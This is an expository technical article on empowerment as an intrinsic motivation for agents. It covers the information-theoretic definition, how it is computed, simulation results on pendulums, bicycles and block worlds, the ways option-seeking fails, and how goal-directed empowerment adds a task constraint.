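# Empowerment as an intrinsic motivation for AI agents, and how goals are built into it

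## What is empowerment, and how is it calculated?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it later. In this literature, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a computer game character or an animal. If all of an agent's actions lead to the same result, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two results, its empowerment is one bit, and each doubling of the number of results adds another bit.

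Designers usually steer an adaptive system with a utility function, a formula that ranks situations from worse to better, and they have to write and adjust a new one for each task. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one that would work for any agent, and proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They noticed that good Othello players try to keep many moves available, that high rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and that money lets a person do more things. In each case, it helps to be able to do many things, even before knowing which of them one will want to do. They summarized this as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

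A drive like this, which comes from the agent's own make-up rather than from an external reward, is called an intrinsic motivation. Curiosity is the best-known example. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, point out that empowerment identifies the states worth being in once the agent knows how its surroundings respond, rather than encouraging exploration as curiosity does. In more recent work on AI safety, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) treats empowerment as one candidate for measuring both the power that an AI system might amass and the power that people might lose to such systems.

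The original measure of empowerment does not refer to a goal. Most agents are built with one, and much of the later research concerns how to combine empowerment with goals. That research describes goals in terms of decision processes and influence in terms of communication channels.

### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The process also has a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. Empowerment uses all of these except the reward, which normally defines the agent's goal.

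A policy is the agent's rule for choosing what to do in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards it collects over time, and many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that the sum stays finite. The action-value Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected return from every state, and its action-values, written Q*, satisfy a recursion that bears the name of Richard Bellman:

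Q*(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · [ reward + max over a′ of Q*(s′,a′) ], summed over s′.

The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of the best continuation, averaged over the states the action might lead to. Suppose an agent on a grid loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal four steps away, and its moves never fail. A step towards the goal then has an optimal action-value of −4. Standing still for one step has a value of −5, and a step directly away from the goal has a value of −6. An agent's regret is the expected return it loses compared with the best policy, so standing still once adds 1 to its regret.

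### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

The other half of the vocabulary comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity X is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely options has 3 bits, and a certainty has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

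I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information measures how many bits, on average, one quantity reveals about another. When X is an action and Y its result, the formula H(Y) − H(Y|X) combines what *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) calls variety and controllability. The first term is large when many different results occur, and the term subtracted from it is small when the action settles which of them occurs. If pressing any button on a machine spins a roulette wheel, the results vary but the choice of button doesn't affect them, so the mutual information between button and number is zero.

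Mutual information depends on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity removes that dependence by letting the sender choose the input probabilities as well as possible:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y), with the channel probabilities P(y|x) held fixed.

*Empowerment*, a second 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, points out that mutual information is symmetric and so cannot distinguish cause from effect, whereas channel capacity is directional because it assumes complete control over the input. For the same reason, the channel probabilities must describe what happens when the agent intervenes. Someone who opens an umbrella whenever it rains will find that umbrellas and wet streets are closely correlated, but has no influence over the rain.

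### The definition

Empowerment applies capacity to the channel that runs from an agent's actions, through the world, to what comes out later. The agent starts in state s, picks a sequence of h actions and carries it out. The sequence is the message, and the state after h steps is what arrives at the other end. The h-step empowerment of s is

E_h(s) = max over p(a₁…a_h) of I(A₁…A_h ; S_h | S₀ = s).

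The number h is the horizon. Influence that appears only after h steps does not count. The probabilities that achieve the maximum are best called a probing distribution, because they serve to test the channel.

Klyubin and colleagues took the output to be the agent's sensor reading after h steps, not the state of the world. They explain why with two examples in their second paper. Turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if one looks only at the page, but different results if one also feels one's hands. There is also no obvious place to stop adding detail. A neurosurgeon might observe that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the effect will never know they have that control. If only what the agent can perceive counts, no outside observer has to decide which differences to include.

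An agent that perceives the whole state needs no distinction between sensor and state. Catenacci Volpi and Polani assume such an agent in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* and use the state throughout. For worlds without noise, *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment measured through the sensor can never exceed empowerment measured over the state. The two are equal only if the sensor can distinguish the end states that an optimal choice of actions would use. Klyubin and colleagues give an example in which an agent on a grid can push a box. When the agent sensed both its own position and the box's, its five-step empowerment ranged from 5.93 to 7.79 bits, increasing as it got closer to the box. When it sensed only its own position, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as though there were no box. The choice of outcome variable, the part of the future over which influence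 is measured, can therefore change the result.

An agent's estimate of its empowerment also depends on whether it knows its starting state. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. If the agent knows where it is, its four moves lead to four predictable places, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it is, it cannot connect any move with a final position, so the empowerment it can calculate is zero. The calculations below assume an agent that knows its state and observes it fully.

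### Small cases

In a world without noise, the action sequence determines the outcome, so H(S_h|A₁…A_h) is zero and only the variety term remains. That term is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in h steps. One example is a grid where the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and moving into a wall leaves it where it was.

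| Position | Horizon | Reachable cells | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| Beside one wall | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| Dead end | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Open space | 2 | 13 | 3.70 |

In open space, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells within n steps, which gives the 5 and the 13. Klyubin and colleagues mapped a walled ten-by-ten maze in this way. Across the maze, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 to 2.32 bits, and ten-step empowerment from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. The ten-step map resembled a map of how close each cell is, on average, to all the others, but they warn that the resemblance would not hold if, for example, a predator entered the maze.

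The two-step case also shows why the definition needs a maximum. The 25 sequences of two actions lead to only 13 destinations. Five of the sequences end where they began, while only one leads to the cell two steps due north. If the agent chose among the 25 sequences with equal probability, it would reach some cells more often than others, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. Shifting probability towards the sequences with rarer destinations can make all 13 destinations equally likely, which raises the mutual information to its maximum of 3.70 bits.

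The difference can be far larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes a state with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one result and the last to another. With equal probabilities the mutual information is about 0.08 bits, which suggests that the agent has almost no influence. But the agent can choose between two distinct results, so the capacity is 1 bit. The paper's three-state example shows the same effect at long horizons. One state offers two distinct options but also a way into a trap that no action can undo. At a horizon of five, most of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, and weighting them equally gives about 0.2 bits. Capacity stays at 1 bit because duplicate sequences don't affect the maximum.

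Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose an agent has two actions, left and right, and the world swaps their effects 10% of the time. If the agent uses both equally often, the result has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the action is known, the remaining uncertainty about the result is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the empowerment. Without noise it would be 1 bit, so swapping one move in ten removes nearly half of the agent's empowerment, even though it can still reach both places.

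### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting no longer works once there is noise, and calculating empowerment then requires searching for the best input probabilities. The usual method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972.

An agent in state s draws an action sequence a with probability p(a) and carries it out. An observer knows s and p but sees only the resulting state s′, and has to assign a probability q(a|s′) to every sequence the agent might have taken. The observer's score is the logarithm of q(a|s′)/p(a) for the sequence that the agent did take. Somebody who ignores the result and repeats p scores zero. Somebody who learns from the result scores above zero on average. The identity behind the algorithm, which Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*,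 set out for this setting, is

I(A;S′|s) = max over q of the expected value of log₂ [ q(a|s′) / p(a) ].

So mutual information is the best average score any observer can achieve. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over p, and the algorithm alternates between improving q and improving p.

1. Hold the action probabilities p fixed and find the best guess. Bayes' rule supplies it: q(a|s′) is p(a)·P(s′|s,a), divided by the sum of the same product over all sequences.
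2. Hold the guess q fixed and find the best action probabilities. Make p(a) proportional to 2 raised to the expected value of log₂ q(a|s′), which favours the sequences that the observer can recognise from their results.

Neither step can lower the score. Leibfried and colleagues state that the alternation converges to the true maximum from any starting point that gives every sequence some probability, at a rate of order 1/N, where N is the number of rounds. This condition matters because each round in effect multiplies each old probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays zero.

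Programs normally combine the two steps. Let d(a) be the expected value, over the results of sequence a, of log₂ [ P(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s) ], where P(s′|s) is the average probability of s′ over all sequences, weighted by their current probabilities. d(a) measures how much the distribution of a's results differs from this average distribution. Each round multiplies p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The average of d(a) under p is the current estimate of empowerment, and Jung and colleagues stop when this estimate changes by less than a chosen tolerance.

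In the example with 100 actions, one round is enough. The odd action starts with a probability of 0.01 and a d of 6.64 bits, while each of the others has a d of 0.014 bits. After multiplication and rescaling, the odd action has a probability of one half, the other 99 share the other half, and the score is 1 bit.

Noise generally makes the search slower. Consider an agent that can either wait, which never moves it, or push, which moves it half the time. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. Waiting has a d of 0.415 and pushing 0.208, because a failed push looks the same as waiting. The first round therefore lowers the probability of pushing to 0.46 and raises the estimate to 0.317 bits. The second lowers the probability to 0.44 and raises the estimate to 0.320 bits. The process settles at a probability of 0.40 and an empowerment of 0.322 bits. Both actions then have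 a d of 0.322, so shifting probability between them would not increase the mutual information.

The method's weakness is that it needs the transition probabilities for every action sequence. With five actions and a horizon of ten, there are almost ten million sequences from each state. For large environments, researchers have used learned approximations instead, as Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in *Scaling Empowered Agents*. Catenacci Volpi and Polani's variant, goal-directed empowerment, keeps the exact algorithm and adds an action-value term to the exponent.

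### Scoring a state is not behaving

The algorithm returns the state's empowerment and a set of probabilities over action sequences, which are not the agent's policy. In a dead end, for example, the probabilities are one half for leaving and one half for staying, but an agent that seeks empowerment leaves, because the dead end scores 1 bit and the corridor cell next to it scores 1.58 bits. Salge and colleagues (2013, 2014) stress this distinction, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state". *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls it the "probing policy", which is apt as long as "policy" is not taken in its usual sense.

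An agent could act on the probing distribution. An observer would then learn as much as possible about the agent's actions from its future state. Leibfried and colleagues distinguish this use from the more common one, in which the agent moves towards states with high scores, and note that the two may produce different behaviour.

### Open loop and closed loop

The definition above is open-loop, meaning that the agent commits to all h actions at the outset and does not react to what happens. This simplifies the calculation because each sequence counts as a single action. Real agents do react to what they observe, and a closed-loop version accounts for this by letting later actions depend on what has happened so far. The two versions can give very different results.

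Suppose a coin toss decides which of two switches lights a lamp, and the agent sees the toss before pressing one. The final state records only whether the lamp is on. If the agent commits to a switch before the toss, the lamp lights half the time whichever switch it chose, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. If its choice can depend on the toss, the agent can reliably light the lamp by pressing the working switch or leave it off by pressing the other, so its closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

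Philippe Capdepuy extended the measure to closed loops with a quantity called directed information, and *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts his version as the more general starting point. Directed information adds up, step by step, the information the actions so far provide about the next state beyond what the earlier states provide. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply it to the agent's whole path through the states. They show that the result is at least the open-loop value, because a sequence fixed in advance is a reactive rule that ignores what the agent sees. It is also at most h times log₂ of the number of actions. In a deterministic world, reacting gains nothing because the agent could have foreseen everything it sees.

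Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios. This is plausible for short horizons and mild noise. But the open-loop figure can badly understate what an agent can do when it has to cope with an unpredictable world over many steps, as the lamp example shows.

### Potential and effective empowerment

Capacity describes what an agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call this potential empowerment and distinguish it from effective empowerment, the mutual information that a particular set of behaviours achieves. Their behaviours are "skills", each a complete reactive policy with a label z. Effective empowerment is the information that the label carries about a later state when the agent draws its skill at random. Potential empowerment is the largest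 value that any set of skills could reach, so the effective empowerment of an agent's actual skills is a lower bound on it. On the open grid, an agent that only moves north or south has an effective one-step empowerment of at most 1 bit, while the potential empowerment there is 2.32 bits.

Ji and colleagues also depart from the 2005 definition by looking at the state after a random number of steps instead of exactly h steps, with a discount factor setting how far ahead that tends to be. The distinction between potential and effective empowerment does not depend on this choice. They illustrate the distinction with a hiker on a mountain. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the summit and stays there, because every trail down begins at that point. Effective empowerment is high for a set of skills that each take a different trail from the summit to the bottom. Many methods that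 teach robots a repertoire of distinguishable skills maximise effective empowerment from a given starting state, and some of the researchers who developed them call this empowerment. Such methods would teach a robot that starts at the summit to take many different trails down, but they give a robot that starts elsewhere no reason to climb there.

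## What does an agent do when it maximises empowerment alone, and where does that fail?

An agent turns empowerment into behaviour by climbing it. At every step it uses its model of the world to predict the state that each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action that leads to the highest score:

a* = the action that maximises the expected value of E_h(s′), where s′ is the next state.

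The agent then repeats the process from its new state, which makes this greedy ascent. A state's score covers everything the agent could do over the following h steps, but the agent looks only one step ahead when it chooses an action. It doesn't plan a route to a distant high-scoring state or add up scores over time the way an agent maximising return adds up rewards.

### Pendulums and bicycles

Jung and colleagues tried this rule on simulated control problems that engineers normally solve by writing down an objective. In one, a pole hangs from a motor too weak to lift it in a single turn, so the motor has to swing it back and forth to build up enough energy. The agent had five motor settings and looked three steps ahead, so each score took account of 125 action sequences. It swung the pole upright and balanced it for the rest of the 20-second run. Its behaviour was nearly the same as the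 fastest possible solution, which Jung and colleagues computed for an agent with the explicit goal of getting the pole upright.

In the bicycle problem, the agent can turn the handlebar and shift the rider's weight. A lean of more than 12 degrees counts as a fall, after which no action has any effect, so a fallen bicycle has zero empowerment. Jung and colleagues started the bicycle at leans of up to 10 degrees to either side, often already tipping further. Greedy ascent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of these starts, and in many of the cases where it failed, no controller could have prevented the fall.

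To get these results, Jung and colleagues adjusted the empowerment measure for each task until the agent, which had no goal of its own, behaved as they wanted. They picked the shortest horizon that gave the desired behaviour, and set the length of a time step and the amount of noise by trial and error. Noise matters because continuous motion hardly ever leads to exactly the same state twice, so without it every action sequence would count as a separate result and every state would get the maximum score. With too much noise, the results can't be told apart. In their hardest problem, swinging a two-link pendulum up into a handstand, they also gave the agent a ready-made balancing action taken from a conventional controller.

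### Rebuilding the surroundings

Greedy ascent can also lead an agent to change its environment. Salge and colleagues put an agent into a small Minecraft-like world of earth blocks, where it could walk, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it. They measured only the agent's influence over its own position 15 steps later. With 12 possible actions at each step, there are about 15 quadrillion sequences of that length, so the agent tried 1,000 at random and counted the different places where they ended.

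The same rule produced different worlds depending on the agent's body. An agent that could climb one block at a time dug down and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent cleared a shaft through the middle, because blocks are only obstacles to it. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, since it could never get back out of a hole. The climber and the flyer each ended up with more empowerment in their own world than the other would have had there.

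Salge and colleagues then added lava, which kills an agent that stands next to it. A dead agent's moves have no effect, so its empowerment is zero. The agents therefore avoided the lava, even though dying carried no explicit penalty. When a stream of lava cut the world in two, the agent usually fetched a block, laid it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. It built this bridge without planning to, because holding a block gave it more options and placing the block over the lava gave it more still.

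This avoidance of death follows from the definition of empowerment, but it requires the agent to know beforehand that lava would end its influence. The agent has no separate interest in survival, because a living agent whose actions change nothing scores the same as a dead one.

### Why the agent seeks unstable points

Why should empowerment peak where a pole is upright? Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, answer this with control theory. They assume that the agent's pushes and the noise are both small, and compare the result of a push with the path that the system would follow without one. The later state then shifts in proportion to the pushes:

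shift in later state = F × pushes + noise.

F is the sensitivity matrix. Each entry gives the distance that one part of the later state moves for each unit of an earlier push, and it comes from multiplying together the effects of all the steps in between. Communication engineers know the capacity of this kind of channel:

empowerment = max ½ Σ log₂(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), where the σᵢ add up to P.

Here ρᵢ measures how strongly the system amplifies pushes in direction i, P is the total power the agent can use, and σᵢ is the share it puts into that direction. With one direction and ρσ = 3, empowerment is 1 bit. If ρ were five times as large and σ stayed the same, empowerment would be 2 bits.

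An agent that maximises this score therefore moves to where the system is most sensitive to its actions. For example, a nudge decides which way an upright pole falls, while a hanging pole drifts back to the bottom whichever way the agent pushes it. Tiomkin and colleagues also connect the measure to Lyapunov exponents, which describe how fast two nearly identical starting points drift apart and are a standard test for chaos. The sensitivity matrix yields these exponents over a very long horizon and for a single early push, restricted to the directions in which the agent can push.

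The formula also takes much less computation than a search over action sequences. Tiomkin and colleagues used it to swing up a one-kilogram pendulum with about a tenth of the torque needed to hold it out horizontally. The agent looked half a second ahead and took about 13 seconds to get the pendulum upright. They also balanced a double pendulum by applying torque only at its middle joint, this time without a ready-made balancing action. But they warn that the method "leads an agent only to very specific points in the state space", and doubt that greedy ascent could control something as complex as a humanoid robot. They recommend combining empowerment with goals.

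### Scoring with policies instead of scripts

In all these experiments the agent chooses a new action at every step, so it can react to events. But the score it maximises is open-loop, meaning it is calculated as if the agent committed to a sequence of actions in advance. This makes some safe places look dangerous. On a narrow bridge in a gusty wind, an agent committed to its next ten steps can't correct for a gust, so most of the possible sequences end in a fall. The bridge gets a low score and the agent avoids it, even though it could cross safely by adjusting its steps along the way.

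Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, repair this by letting the agent test the channel with reactive policies. The resulting closed-loop measure, process empowerment, is how much the choice of policy affects the outcome. They compared the two versions on a windy bridge, in a hallway with obstacles and random disturbances, and in a race against an opponent that sometimes interferes. Agents using process empowerment coped better with the disturbances. So far the measure exists only for discrete environments, and it corrects an agent's estimate of its own influence without giving the agent any additional purpose.

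### Empowered states and useful states

In the pendulum task, the goal is at the system's most sensitive point, but in many other tasks it isn't. If the task were to keep the same pole hanging still, greedy ascent would swing it away from the goal and hold it upright. On the grid described earlier, a corner has lower empowerment than open space. Suppose the goal is in a corner and the agent loses a point for every step before reaching it. An agent that follows empowerment alone would stay in the open and lose points indefinitely.

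Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, around the destination. The taxi should visit both places, though no reward had marked them. But the rise was larger at the destination because a delivery restarts the simulation and returns the taxi to the centre of the grid, which it couldn't otherwise have reached so quickly. An agent that maximises empowerment is attracted to extra ways of affecting the world, whether or not they are useful to anyone.

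The most empowered state may be a good place to start from, but an agent that maximises empowerment alone has no reason to leave it. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who keeps options open by standing in the middle of the goal while waiting for a penalty. To save the penalty, the goalkeeper has to dive, and a goalkeeper lying in one corner has far fewer options. An agent following greedy ascent on empowerment would therefore stay in the middle instead of diving.

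In the block world, the climbing agent had built its staircase after about 700 turns and then mostly stayed at the top. The agent that could not climb scored its position partly on the places it could reach by digging down, even though it would never dig down, because that would destroy its other options. Salge and colleagues mention a variant called sustainable empowerment, which counts only the states from which the agent could return. This would keep such options from inflating the score, but the agent would also place no value on any irreversible action, including those that complete a task.

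Under greedy ascent, the agent stays put if every neighbouring state scores lower than its present one, even if a much better state lies a few steps further on. Salge and colleagues found that randomness in their estimates helped, because an occasional wrong score pushed the agent out of a state where it was stuck.

### The horizon changes the answer

An agent that maximises empowerment also needs a horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it counts its options, and the definition of empowerment does not fix one. In the three-state example of Jung and colleagues, the state with two distinct options has an empowerment of 1 bit at every horizon. A neighbouring state has two actions with overlapping results. Its empowerment is 0.77 bits at one step but 1.12 bits at two, because the agent can reach a third destination in two steps. At five steps it is still slightly higher than the first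 state's, at 1.01 bits. In the same environment, an agent therefore prefers the first state if it looks one step ahead and the neighbouring state if it looks two steps ahead.

The strength of the agent's actions can have the same effect, as Salge and colleagues noted in 2013. Suppose, in the capacity formula above, that one state amplifies pushes in a single direction with ρ = 8, and another amplifies them in two directions with ρ = 3 each. With a power of 1, the agent's empowerment is 1.58 bits in the first state and 1.32 in the second. With a power of 10, it is 3.17 bits in the first and 4 in the second. More power favours states with several sensitive directions over those with a single, more sensitive one, so upgrading a robot's motors could change which states it moves towards.

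An agent's task often suggests how far ahead the agent should look. Without a task, the designer has to choose this horizon some other way. In the pendulum experiments, the designers chose it based on whether the pole ended up upright.

### Objects with many settings

Agents that seek out surprising observations can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because they never learn to predict it. An agent that maximises empowerment avoids this trap because it can't control the static, but Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that it may get stuck on a switch with many settings. If a dial has 64 positions and the agent can choose any of them in one action, standing next to the dial is worth at least 6 bits, more than twice as much as standing in open space on the grid. Empowerment counts the distinguishable results the agent can produce, regardless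 of whether any of them matters.

Belikov describes two further cases, in which the agent is also rewarded for the influence it actually exerts. A robot with a notebook can earn the maximum reward by writing random symbols, because the page then shows every action the robot took. Two agents can also both earn a high reward from a meaningless exchange if one sends a random message and the other always gives a reply that depends on it, because the reply then identifies the message.

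Belikov thinks the agent's own objective probably can't solve this, and that the remedy has to come from the environment. If every action used energy, and a tired agent's movements became unreliable, then staying at the dial would eventually lower its empowerment and it would have to leave to recharge. Other agents might also disturb it, unless they settled on a dial each. Belikov proposes experiments on energy limits but reports none. The existing evidence isn't very encouraging. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, simulated an empowerment-seeking agent that had to eat to keep moving. It went back and forth between the food and its favourite place, the middle of a room, which hunger made it leave only for as long as it took to eat.

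### Influence without exploration

Seeking influence may lead an agent to investigate its surroundings, since knowledge usually helps with control. Tiomkin and colleagues expect empowerment to be useful for exploration early in learning. However, when Jung and colleagues had their pendulum agent learn how the pendulum moved, they supplemented empowerment with an explicit incentive to try unfamiliar things. They raised the score of any state whose consequences the agent was unsure about, up to the highest possible value for a completely unknown state.

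In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that an agent maximising empowerment alone can make the wrong choice. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. If it inspects the machine, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off. If it plays, the display stays on and shows digits that the agent can control, along with random colours, but the agent never gets the answer. It can hear the alarm in either mode.

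Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether an agent could reconstruct the record of one from the record of the other. By this test, playing is strictly worse than inspecting as exploration. An agent that inspected can reconstruct what playing would have been like, because it has heard the same alarm and knows the rule that drives the display, so it can generate suitable digits and colours itself. An agent that played can't reconstruct the inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring, and any method of guessing must be wrong at least half the time in one of these cases.

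Here the agent receives empowerment as a reward at every step, rather than greedily increasing it. The reward is 1 bit when the agent can affect the next display reading that counts, and zero when that reading comes from the alarm or the display is off. If the agent inspects with probability s, its long-run average reward is (1 − s)/2 bits per step. This average is highest at s = 0, so the policies that maximise it are exactly those that never inspect. The same holds for discounted rewards and for every horizon.

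The result concerns one environment, built for the purpose, with a choice that the agent can't undo, so it doesn't show how often empowerment misleads agents in practice. Several rewards for rare or surprising observations also fail on the same machine. Viteri and colleagues show that a reward for the total information gained about the world avoids the problem, at least when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some chance of being the real one. An agent rewarded only for empowerment will choose control over knowledge when it has to choose between them.

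### Paying the agent to use its options

One way to stop an agent from hoarding options is to reward it for using them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues propose the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent maximises the entropy of its future path through actions and states. Its return is

Σ γᵗ [ α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ) ],

where γ is the discount factor. The first entropy is high when the agent varies its actions, and the second is high when their results are unpredictable. The weights α and β set the importance of each. Death ends all variety, so this agent avoids it too, but it gains nothing from standing in a place with many exits unless it goes through them.

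Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared an empowerment agent with a path-entropy agent in simulations, and the two behaved differently. In a grid world with food, the empowerment agent kept to its route between the room's centre and the food, while the path-entropy agent stored up energy and wandered through all four rooms. With a pole on a moving cart, the empowerment agent held the pole nearly upright, while the path-entropy agent swung it from side to side without letting it fall, which the researchers call dancing.

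In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, the agents live on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners, and either source may turn out to be empty. The path-entropy agent travelled between them about 13 times per thousand steps, while the empowerment agent stayed close to one. The comparison is not entirely fair to empowerment, because the sources are eight moves apart and the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, so it could not take the other source into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote left out a ten-step version because of the computation it required. Moreno-Bote, an author of both studies, also helped to devise the principle that the path-entropy agent follows.

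Maximising path entropy prevents idleness, but the agent still has no task. An agent that dances with the pole is no more use to somebody who wants the cart moved than one that holds the pole still. If β is above zero, the agent may also be drawn to places where its actions have random results, which it would avoid if it were maximising empowerment.

### Influencing and being influenced

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* identifies a drawback of influence that does not depend on where the agent is. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as how much its observations influence its actions. They measure it with the same kind of directed information as closed-loop empowerment, but in the opposite direction. An agent's plasticity is identical to its environment's empowerment, because the agent's observations are the environment's actions.

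The two quantities draw on a common budget. For an agent and an environment that exchange actions A and observations O over a period, a conservation law says that

I(A;O) = information flowing from actions to observations + information flowing from observations to actions.

The left-hand side has an upper limit, which is 10 bits for ten rounds with two possible actions and two possible observations. If the agent picks its actions at random and each observation repeats the latest action, all 10 bits flow outwards and the agent learns nothing from what it sees. Any bits that flow inwards, because the agent's actions depend on its observations, are unavailable for influence. This applies to the influence an agent exerts during an actual exchange, not to the potential empowerment of a state. The theorem shows only that the outward and inward flows can conflict. Well below the limit, an agent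 can have more of both.

The conflict matters because most useful work requires an agent to respond to what it finds, such as obstacles, mistakes or changed instructions. An agent that maximises influence alone has no reason to reserve any of the budget for responding, just as it has no reason to leave the top of its staircase. But removing empowerment altogether would discard the readiness that kept the bicycle upright and got the block-world agent across the lava. The designer has to make an agent keep its options open and still do its task.

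## How does goal-directed empowerment put a goal into the measure?

One way to combine the two aims is goal-directed empowerment (GDE), which counts an agent's influence only over ways of acting that serve its task well enough. Catenacci Volpi and Polani published the idea online in December 2020 and in print in 2023. Ordinary empowerment lets the probing distribution put any probabilities on the agent's action sequences, but GDE requires the sequences to have, on average, at least a chosen action-value. As the chosen level rises, fewer distributions qualify, so the agent's measured influence stays the same or falls.

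### The value of a sequence

An ordinary action-value Q(s,a) rates a single action, but empowerment looks at whole sequences of h actions. Catenacci Volpi and Polani therefore extend the action-value to sequences:

Q(s, a₁…a_h) = expected value of [ r₁ + … + r_h + V(s′) ].

Here r₁ to r_h are the rewards the agent collects during the sequence, s′ is the state it ends in, and V(s′) is the expected return from s′ if the agent then follows a given policy. With h = 1, this is the ordinary action-value. Catenacci Volpi and Polani always use the optimal policy after the sequence, though they note that a worse one might suit an agent that knows less.

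The agent four steps from its goal loses one point per time step. If it takes two steps towards the goal, it loses 2 points during them and 2 more covering the remaining distance, so this sequence has a value of −4. A step forward followed by a pause has a value of −5, a step forward and a step back −6, and two steps away −8. The agent loses 2 points during each of the four sequences, so their values differ only because they end at different distances from the goal.

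The value of a sequence is its average return over all possible outcomes. A sequence that always returns −2 has the same value as one that returns −1 or −3 with equal probability. GDE therefore does not account for how risky a sequence is for the task.

### The definition

The h-step GDE of a state s is

GDE_h(s) = max over p(a₁…a_h) of I(A₁…A_h ; S_h | S₀ = s), subject to E[ Q(s, A₁…A_h) ] ≥ Q̄(s).

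The first part is the definition of empowerment. The condition after it is new, and its threshold, Q̄(s), can differ from state to state.

Suppose an agent has four actions, each certain to lead to a different state, with action-values of −1, −2, −2 and −3. Without a threshold, the best probing distribution gives each action a probability of one quarter. The agent's empowerment is then 2 bits, and the mean action-value is −2. Requiring a mean action-value of at least −1.5 rules this distribution out, so probability has to move to the best action. The best distribution that still qualifies has probabilities of 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0.0625. Its mean action-value is exactly −1.5, and the agent's empowerment falls to 1.62 bits.

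| Threshold | Best probabilities | Mean action-value | GDE (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or lower | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −2 | 2 |
| −1.5 | 0.5625, 0.1875, 0.1875, 0.0625 | −1.5 | 1.62 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Above −1 | None qualify | – | Does not exist |

GDE can never exceed empowerment, because removing candidate distributions cannot raise the maximum. The two are equal when the constraint is slack, meaning that some distribution that maximises empowerment already meets the threshold, as in the first row.

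If the threshold is higher than the value of the best sequence, no distribution can meet it and GDE does not exist. This differs from a GDE of zero, which occurs at a threshold of −1 because the agent can meet it only by taking the first action, so it cannot vary its actions to influence the outcome. At a threshold of −0.9, GDE does not exist because the agent cannot perform that well.

A threshold can also be out of reach because the agent commits to its actions in advance. Suppose the agent in the earlier lamp example earns a point if the lamp is on at the end. An agent that reacts to the coin toss always earns the point, but an agent that follows any fixed sequence of actions earns half a point on average. With a threshold of 0.8, GDE does not exist, even though the task is easy.

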